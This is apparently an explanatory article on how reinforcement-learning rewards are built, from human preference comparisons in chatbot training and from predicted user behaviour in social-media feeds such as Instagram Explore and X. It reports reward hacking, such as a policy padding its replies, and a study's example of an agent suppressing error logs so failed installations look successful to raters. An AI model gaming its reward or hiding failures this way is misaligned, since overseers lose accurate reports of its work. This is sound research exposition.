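# Reward Models from Human Preferences and Reward Signals from Predicted Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning

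## Two ways to turn what people want into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high score. At each step the system observes a state, such as the position in a game or the conversation so far, and takes an action, which may change the state. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, and training adjusts the policy. After each action the system receives a number, the reward signal. Training tries to make the sum of these numbers over time as large as possible, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

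$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a chatbot, a social media feed or a language-teaching app has no such score. Its true objective is what the people concerned want from it, which designers can't measure directly, so they have to use some other number as the reward. They can ask people to judge what the system produces and train a model on the answers, which gives a preference reward model. Or they can predict what people will do (click, reply, come back tomorrow, remember a word) and combine the predictions by a rule they choose, which gives a behaviour-based reward.

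Writing the reward by hand rarely works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. People could instead demonstrate the task, but only if they can perform it themselves, which rules out controlling a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's. A person could also score every action as the robot makes it, but this would take too much of the person's time, because training can require thousands of hours of experience.

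Language poses a more basic problem than sensors do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models from people's judgements, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, which fit together badly. To show why, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. No fact settles which poem is better, and a reader may prefer one and change her mind after reading ten more. In reinforcement learning, however, a given action in a given state is supposed to earn a fixed return.

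### Asking people which is better

Building a preference reward model starts with a language model that already writes passable replies. Designers give it a prompt and sample two replies. The 2017 experiments on games and simulated robots instead used pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. It helps to sample replies from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and the scores have to be reliable on the kind of text the model in training produces.

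Someone then reads both replies and marks the better one. Comparison is popular because people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. Some forms offer five grades, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an early one from Anthropic had eight grades and no tie. Teams usually discard the grade before training and keep only the winner. Lambert points out that the winner may still be a bad answer, because both replies can be wrong and the label records only which was better. Paid professionals supply most of this data for the best-known models. AI systems also supply some of the labels, but the companies do not publish the proportion.

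The next step turns comparisons into scores. A neural network reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, r. To connect the numbers with the choices, designers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Dividing this probability by the probability of the opposite choice gives the odds, which equal e^(r(A) − r(B)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards of all the moments in each clip and use the two totals as the scores.

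Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{winner preferred to loser})$$

The loss is 0.11 if the network gave the winner a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave even odds, and 2.30 if it gave the winner only a 10% chance, so the loss for a confident mistake is more than twenty times the loss for a confident correct prediction. Once fitted, the network can score replies that no person has read, which makes the method affordable.

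Finally, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons and has errors, so training also steers the policy towards replies that the model overrates. Suppose raters often picked the longer answer because it contained more information. The reward model may learn to score length, and the policy then learns to pad its replies. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in ways that do not serve the true objective. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert attributes part of the problem to mismatched aims, since designers train the reward model to classify preferences correctly rather than to produce a good policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more exactly, as what happens when a stand-in reward correlates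 with the true reward on the states and actions that the starting policy meets, but the correlation breaks down as training optimises the stand-in.

The usual defence is to keep the policy near the model it started from, where the scores are most trustworthy. Designers subtract a charge for distance, the KL penalty, so that training maximises

$$\text{average } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

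Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One can estimate it by sampling replies from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β controls how heavily the divergence is penalised.

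Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, derives the best policy under this objective. It takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e to the power r/β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model finds two replies equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the best policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 485 million to 1 when β is 0.05, the setting in one open-source training library. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but the arithmetic shows that a small penalty does little to restrain the choice between replies the starting model would plausibly write. It mostly restrains the policy from replies the starting model would hardly ever write.

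According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL penalty was still the most common restraint in training from human feedback in 2026, but its role is shrinking in other kinds of training. The makers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped it. Lambert's own group tried a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. Training collapsed less severely but the reward fell, so the group set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Much of this newer training takes its reward from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, which are harder to exploit than a reward model. *Correlated Proxies* also questions the form of the penalty. Its analysis favours using the χ² divergence to compare how often each policy visits each state and action, instead of using KL to compare the probabilities of single actions.

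### Predicting what people will do

A behaviour-based reward starts from records that a product already keeps. Meta (2023) describes the steps for Explore, the part of Instagram that suggests posts from across the platform. For each post a person saw, the logs record whether she clicked it, liked it or asked to see less of its kind. Hundreds of millions of people visit Explore every day, and nobody has to ask them anything, so this data is far more plentiful than paid comparisons.

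A neural network called a behavioural predictor learns from these logs to estimate the probability of each behaviour for a given person and post. Explore's main predictor covers all the behaviours at once and runs only on the hundred or so posts left after earlier, less computationally demanding rounds of selection. Meta can retrain its ranking models every hour to keep up with changing habits. Some predictors estimate an amount instead of a probability. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces leaked TikTok documents that add expected playing time to the probabilities of a play, a like and a comment.

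The predictions then need combining. Meta multiplies each by a weight and sums them, with a minus sign for unwelcome behaviours:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{like}}P(\text{like}) - w_{\text{see less}}P(\text{see less}) + \cdots$$

Most large feeds use a similar weighted sum. X does, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it published its weights in August 2026. The sum rarely determines the ranking alone. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists other factors that designers add, such as the credibility of a source or the variety of a playlist. Explore also applies rules after scoring that filter out potentially harmful posts or keep one author from appearing twice in a row.

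People have to choose the weights, because the logs do not determine them. Milli and colleagues report that employees usually do this using A/B tests (live experiments that assign users at random to different versions of a system), user surveys and their own judgement. Meta automates part of the search. One method tests weights on live users to find settings that raise a chosen goal metric while keeping certain other metrics above set minimums, and can take more than a month. A faster method uses past data to learn how changes in offline measurements relate to changes in live ones, and takes only hours to set up. With both methods, people still decide what is worth having when they choose the goal metric and the minimums.

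Both rewards have a learned part, and the main difference in how they are built is whether that part includes the trade-offs. In a preference reward model, it does. Nobody decides how much a friendly tone should count against a factual error, because the network infers this from which replies people preferred. Designers influence the reward through whom they ask, what instructions they write and which pairs they present. In a behaviour-based reward, the network learns only how likely each behaviour is. Designers choose which behaviours to count and how much weight each gets, and they sometimes write the predictor as well. A teaching app, for instance, might assume that the chance of recalling a word halves with every h days since the last practice, and fit only h. One advantage of hand-set weights, which Milli and colleagues mention, is that designers can read them and change them on purpose.

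Either number can serve as the reward r in training. A chatbot's designers could replace the preference score in the objective above with the predicted probability that the user replies, and change nothing else. A feed that just sorts posts by score already follows a policy of taking the highest immediate reward and ignoring later rewards.

### One pair of posts, scored twice

Suppose a feed has room for one of two posts, and its predictors give these probabilities for a certain group of users:

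| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with weights 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 |

Post B wins by a clear margin. The weights are only illustrative, and the result depends on them. If a reply counted for less than about 1.67 likes, Post A would win with the same predictions.

Now a researcher shows both posts to people from the same group and asks which is better. Three in four choose A. The odds are 3 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Training leads to the same gap, because when three-quarters of the answers favour A, the average loss is smallest at a predicted probability of 0.75.

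The two rewards disagree because they measure different things, so more data would not bring them together. They could disagree even if the predictors were exactly right about who will like and who will reply, and the reward model were exactly right about what people choose when asked. Their margins also can't be compared, since 1.10 is in log-odds and 0.25 is in arbitrary units where a like equals 1. We also can't tell from the arithmetic which reward is closer to the true objective. Either can mislead, since people reply to posts that annoy them and tell interviewers that they prefer serious articles they would have scrolled past.

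### Signals that look like both

Some signals seem to belong on both sides, but they can be sorted by whether the person was answering a question. A survey reply is an elicited judgement, even when the survey appears in the middle of a feed. If designers train a model to predict survey replies and use its output as reward, they have built a preference reward model, even if they add that output to a weighted sum with P(click). When ChatGPT has shown a user two answers and asked for a choice, the user's choice is also an elicited judgement.

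When a user picks one of four pictures from an image generator, the pick is a behaviour, because the user wants a picture and is taking one. Companies do train on these picks, and the data has the same form as comparisons, but the picks are still behaviour whatever formula a company fits to them.

Thumbs-up and heart reactions are hard to classify. They express a judgement, unlike lingering on a page, but no one asked the person for it, and most people never react. A model of these reactions therefore predicts both whether a person will react and what she thinks. Suppose 4% of readers react to one reply and half of those approve, while 1% react to another and 90% of those approve. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 2% for the first reply and 0.9% for the second, so the first scores higher even though a smaller share of the people who reacted approved of it. For this reason, a model of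 thumbs or hearts counts as a behavioural predictor, although the behaviour expresses an opinion. The same is true of models of blocks, reports and requests to see less.

### What happens after the action

Both rewards, as described so far, score one reply or one post at a time. Training from human feedback usually treats a whole reply as a single action, and in a long conversation raters typically judge only the last turn. But a reply or post also changes what the person sees next. On Explore this effect is quite direct, because Meta uses the posts someone has liked, saved or shared to find similar ones, which become candidates for later visits. Each reaction also enters the logs used to train the predictors.

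The sum of rewards over time was meant to handle this. In the example of the two posts, B scores 0.55 today, but if it slightly puts people off, the next two visits might bring only 0.40 each. Post A scores 0.30 today, and the next two visits might bring 0.60 each. Without discounting, A totals 1.50 and B totals 1.35. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are 0.75 and 0.85, so B again has the higher score. The discount factor is another number that designers choose, and here it determines which post people see.

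Summing a reward over a longer period does not by itself make it safer, because what a system shows people can change what they do and want. A policy that maximises replies over a year can get them by showing better posts or by making people more argumentative, and the reward counts both kinds of reply equally. Asking people again at the end of the year helps only partly, because the system may by then have shaped the tastes by which they judge it, and someone has to decide whether their earlier or later wants are the true objective.

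## Theory: what a preference reward model assumes

When a rater marks one of two replies as better, her mark is a record of behaviour, just as a click is. To get a reward from it, designers have to supply an account of how people's choices depend on what they want. The Bradley–Terry model is one such hand-written account.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this account in a general form. They treat many things a person does around a robot as choices that roughly maximise reward. To read a choice, designers must state which options the person had and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. The probability that she picks option c is then

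$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option (this β is different from the one in the KL penalty). At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

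The same formula also applies to behaviour that isn't an explicit comparison. Someone who hits a robot's off switch could have left it running, so designers can read the press as a preference for stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of a preference, because someone made the effort to line them up. In a comparison both replies are on the screen, but in these cases designers have to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

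Preference reward models and behaviour-based rewards therefore differ in which behaviour they start from and in how designers interpret it. The data can't show which interpretation is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same choices fit both a person who wants something and chooses well and a person who wants the opposite and chooses badly. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish the two. Designers have to assume that raters mostly choose what they want, and the usual method assumes much more.

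### Raters see what matters

Chatbots now search the web and run programs, but a rater often sees only the answer or a log of the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and otherwise chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each course of action looks to her, so the policy that maximises this reward is the one that looks best to her.

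In their main example, an AI agent installs software by typing commands, and a rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same empty log as no attempt at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation works half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure (which the user doesn't know about) −6, and not trying 0. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0. If the rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure only one time in ten, she values the empty log at −0.6. She therefore values installing with errors suppressed at 2.7 on average, and training favours it. She would prefer the open installation only if she thought an empty log was more than about 83% likely to mean a hidden failure.

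Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly best policy and the rater overestimates it by more. Suspicious raters cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, and the rater dislikes reading the long logs. If she suspects that a missing message means the installation failed, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. They proved that when the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly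 best policy that doesn't look best.

In simulation, accounting for the rater's beliefs partly corrected for what she couldn't see. Across four cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used her exact beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Her choices still don't provide enough information to determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her choices reveal only an average value for the two. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with suppressed errors, and a correspondingly low value to success without them, would fit every comparison she could make. Outside a simulation, designers also don't know the rater's exact beliefs.

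### Raters share one scale

A reward model gives each reply one score, but raters differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. The paper proves that when every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count here is its average chance of winning against the available options, counting the comparison with itself as one half.

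In their numerical example, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of people, and at 1 by the other 10%, who all value A at 0. Everyone values C at 2. The last column shows the scores from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited comparisons, with C's score set to 0.

| | Average value | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
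| A | 6 | | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | | 90% | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | | 0.33 | 0 |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the highest score because it beats C so often. The fitted model gives B a 54% chance of beating A, when the true figure is 40%. If C had been left out of the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B.

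A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't fix this in general, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose X is worth 0 to everyone, and Y is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half. Y is better on average. If Y were instead worth 1 and −3, it would be worse on average, but the votes would still split evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the scores do rank options by average value if disagreement amounts to random noise that is independent, has the same distribution for every option, and is not too unusual. Average value may not be the right goal either, since it gives great influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

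They also tested a practical case, using comparisons for which Anthropic had asked some raters to pick the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers had a language model relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not reveal which criterion applied. They then scored 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs. A model trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs.

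As a remedy, they trained the network to output a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. Scoring replies by the bottom of that range, which is very low when the two criteria conflict, reduced the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the same data. Because the relabelling made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data, these figures show that the mechanism works but don't measure how much it matters in a commercial chatbot.

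### Raters stand in for users

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose maker asks customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are well off. The information is worth −1 to each of them, because it wastes their time, and 10 to each of the others, so showing it is worth 1.2 on average. But the well-off 80% vote against it, so a reward model fitted to the votes scores showing it ln 4, or about 1.39, lower than not showing it.

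Now suppose the company hires raters instead, and 60% of them have low incomes. The same information scores 0.41 above the alternative, although nobody's preferences have changed. The score depends on the mix of people who answer, and more answers from the same mix only make the estimate more precise. A paid rater reading about college aid also has no tuition bill, so she may judge the reply by how thorough it looks.

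Designers can add some of the hidden context to the reward model's input. If the input included the student's income, the model could learn a separate score for each group. Designers would still need raters who can judge for each group, and the chatbot would need to know the student's income.

### A fragment reflects the whole

The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards in it, which Christiano and colleagues used as the clip's score. It leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends, which people may consider when they judge the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. If the clip stops before the crash, its partial return is higher than that of a clip in which a car is only scraped.

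Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onwards. Suppose a delivery van pays 1 for every move and earns 50 at its destination, four moves away. In clip A it drives two squares in the wrong direction and picks up a coin worth 1 on each. In clip B it drives two squares towards the destination.

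| | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: away, two coins | 0 | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| Clip B: towards the destination | −2 | 46 | 48 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry model gives A an 88% chance of being chosen if people judge by partial return, and B an 88% chance if they judge by regret. A designer who wrongly assumes partial return will therefore misread the most common choice, B, and conclude that coins are worth less than they are, or that driving on the squares near the destination is rewarding in itself.

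To test which account fits better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person learned the rewards of a similar delivery game as dollar amounts, drove the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret fit these preferences better than partial return, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that the regret formula typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and partial return about 54%.

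With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned under the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned under the partial return assumption. With several hundred preferences, both led to near-optimal driving on every training set. These results include a second batch of clips that the researchers collected solely to help partial return. Without that batch, rewards learned under partial return led to driving worse than random.

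### Steering raters towards the formula

When people don't choose as the formula requires, designers can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the true rewards of the delivery game. They then showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, taught others to calculate it, and for others only reworded the question. Each group that saw the numbers had about 40 people, and each of the other groups had nine or ten.

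| Intervention | Target | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the calculation | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teaching the calculation | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
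| Teaching it, then switching to a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

In two cases, how closely people followed a preference model did not match how useful the learned reward was. People who learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the reward learned from their answers was poor, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to limits on what can be learned from such answers. People who learned regret and then moved to a new game did not follow it more closely than the control group, perhaps because they were tired, yet the learned reward improved. The researchers judged these improvements by eye from performance curves, and the groups were small, so the last column is weaker evidence than the one before it.

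Any company can easily reword the question, but the new wording can have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people weigh the expected outcome of a clip. Their answers shifted significantly towards regret instead. The true rewards were unchanged, so the wording alone changed the labels.

Work on chatbot raters supports the same conclusion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues review experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they thought it should have. They also cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that raters have wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and often apply them differently, and D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), who conclude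 that designers should treat preference data as survey results. On that view, the wording of the question and the choice of respondents are part of the reward, and a company that describes a reward model should describe them too.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose that the raters see everything, agree with one another and choose exactly as the formula requires, and that designers can collect unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that if these raters compare clips of every length, the frequencies of their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete runs from the start, their choices don't fully determine the reward. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that has the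 same value in every starting state, would not change their choices. This term adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so the total reward of every run changes by the same constant and the best policy stays the same.

This result depends on raters making mistakes. If 60% of raters choose one clip over another, the difference in reward is small, and if 95% do, it is large. A rater who never errs reveals only which clip is better, not by how much. Knox and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a gamble that gives a reward of 11 half the time and −10 the other half. Its average reward is +0.5, so the best policy takes it over a safe option worth 0. If winning gave 9 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the best policy would refuse. In both cases, an error-free rater who compares outcomes ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. A reward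 model that assigns winning a reward of 9 when the true reward is 11 therefore predicts every comparison correctly but produces the wrong policy.

Raters' mistakes help designers estimate the size of a reward only if they are common enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would choose a safe outcome worth 0 over a prize worth 11 about 1.7 times in 100,000, and over a prize worth 9 about 12 times in 100,000. Few datasets contain enough comparisons of the same pair to distinguish these rates. If every reward were a tenth as large, the rater would choose the safe outcome about 25% or 29% of the time, and a few thousand answers would be enough to tell which.

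Low error on comparisons can also hide a few large mistakes, because accuracy is averaged over the pairs that raters saw. These mistakes can still affect training, which searches for the replies with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one reply in a thousand. Its test accuracy would barely drop, but a policy that samples a thousand replies and keeps the highest-scoring one would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one overrated reply.

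The constant that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined has no effect when the policy chooses between single replies, but it matters when scores add up over a task that can end early. Knox and colleagues consider a game with a reward of −1 per move until the player reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every move doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But the reward per move is now 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Likewise, if a company summed a reward model's scores over a conversation, an arbitrary constant would determine whether the policy prolongs the conversation or ends it.

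Comparing single replies by partial return does not show how much later rewards should count. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers raters who judge by regret while designers assume they judge by partial return. The network then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The designers' mistake can be harmless because advantage takes the future into account, so a policy that always takes the action with the highest advantage is optimal. Training a chatbot on one reply at a time is therefore sound if raters correctly judge where a reply will lead the conversation, but it ignores the future if they judge only how the reply reads.

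Finally, comparisons contain no data on actions that the system could not take when raters made the comparisons. If a company trains a reward model on conversations and later lets the chatbot send emails, it has no data on the emails, so their scores depend on how the network generalises from conversations.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the aim of aligning AI with human preferences. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that a comparison records the resulting preference without the reasons. Using a single score also assumes that people can rank every pair of options. Someone choosing between a kind reply and a frank one may not have decided how much kindness she would give up for frankness, but if she has to pick, the reward model will learn a tradeoff from her choice. They propose training AI systems to meet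 standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on those standards.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds the problem that a system can satisfy the preferences people express by teaching them to want what it offers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer the objection themselves, since they accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. A defender could add that standards also have to come from somebody's judgement, and that training still needs a number for how well a reply meets them. Raters already make this kind of judgement. Under the labelling instructions that Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's, raters choose the more helpful and honest reply, with a friend or an expert as the model of good help. They are judging how well the assistant fills its role,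 and designers can train a reward model on their answers.

The reply is convincing about the method, since a preference reward model can learn from judgements about standards as easily as from judgements of taste. But it doesn't solve the problem of conflicting values. In the jailbreak experiment, the raters' instructions stated standards, yet combining two of them into one score still ranked the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. The reply also doesn't fully answer the worry about shaped preferences, because a system can influence how people apply a standard. But a written standard doesn't change when a user's tastes do, so people who check the system later can hold it to what everyone agreed at the start.

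## Theory: what a behaviour-based reward assumes

The social network X ranks its "For You" feed by predicted behaviour. It published the ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. X's (2026) documentation for the code lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, copying or sending the post to someone, pausing on it and following its author, as well as muting, blocking, reporting and tapping "not interested". A neural network predicts how likely a given viewer is to take each action, and the code combines the predictions in a weighted sum like the one Meta uses for Explore.

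According to Social Media Today, the weights that X published in August include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply (ten times as much as a like, as in the earlier example of two posts), 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.025 to the post's score, the reply adds 0.05 and the report subtracts 0.023, so the risk of a report nearly cancels the chance of a like.

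X's code only sorts posts by this score, after a few adjustments, but the score could serve as the reward for training a policy. A chatbot trained on it would write its own content, so it could try far more options than a feed that chooses among existing posts.

Maximising this score serves the true objective only if people mostly do what is good for them, each action means the same thing whoever takes it, the weights reflect the actions' relative value, and the predictors stay accurate once a policy optimises against them.

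### People do what is good for them

Economists call this assumption revealed preference, because it treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

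Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's own. After each item, system 2 still has something to gain from the session with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it. The item appeals to system 1 with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. System 2 can end the session only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. Each item is worth v̄ on average until system 2 is done, and for every item the user gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

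The user therefore sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items while she still has something to gain, and then another p/(1 − p) that she watches only because system 1 keeps her there:

$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Utility per session |
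|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More reason to stay | 0.923 | 0.50 | 14 | 12 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more gripping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |

The second and third feeds would score the same in an A/B test that measured session length, although one raises utility by a third and the other lowers it by a third. If p rose to 0.92, a session would last 21.5 items and leave the user 1.5 worse off than if she had never opened the app. System 2, which decides whether to open it, foresees the loss, so she quits. As p rises, engagement therefore climbs until she quits, then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

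In this model, whether users come back is better evidence of their welfare than how long they stay, because only system 2 decides whether to return. But it doesn't distinguish between the four feeds in the table, since the user would keep opening all of them.

The problem arises even though the company in the model wants only to make its users happy. Better prediction doesn't solve it, because a platform could predict session length perfectly and still choose the wrong feed. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of X in which the feed moved further from what users cared about as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour.

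Some actions are more impulsive than others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praised an earlier version of Twitter's feed for apparently ignoring how long people pause on a post, because rewarding pauses promotes things people can't help staring at. X now predicts pauses. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August code, gives a weight of 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing time. Taken at face value, 30 seconds of predicted viewing adds the same amount to a post's score as a 24% predicted chance of a like.

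But impulse isn't always harmful. In the formula, p doesn't harm the user until system 2 is done, so a funny video that holds her attention while she still wants to be entertained is harmless. A feed that removed everything gripping could remove much of what she came for.

### An action means the same thing whoever takes it

A child who searches for "panda" probably wants a picture, while an adult may want an encyclopaedia article. Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, point out that a search engine counts a click on either as a success. That works when the page has room for both, but not for an assistant that can give only one answer.

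They also estimated separate rewards for adults and children from the logs of 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum. Exhibits about architecture had an estimated weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. A single weight for everyone would therefore have been wrong for at least one group.

X predicts each viewer's behaviour individually but uses mostly the same weights for everyone. There is at least one exception. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 20 instead of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other. The designers evidently value a conversation between acquaintances more than an argument between strangers, but neither weight depends on whether the viewer would reply in delight or in anger.

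### The weights express relative value

X's weights also compensate for how rare an action is, so that rare actions have a noticeable effect on the ranking, according to the code comments described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The analysis therefore rejects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The formula uses one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of reports a post has already received.

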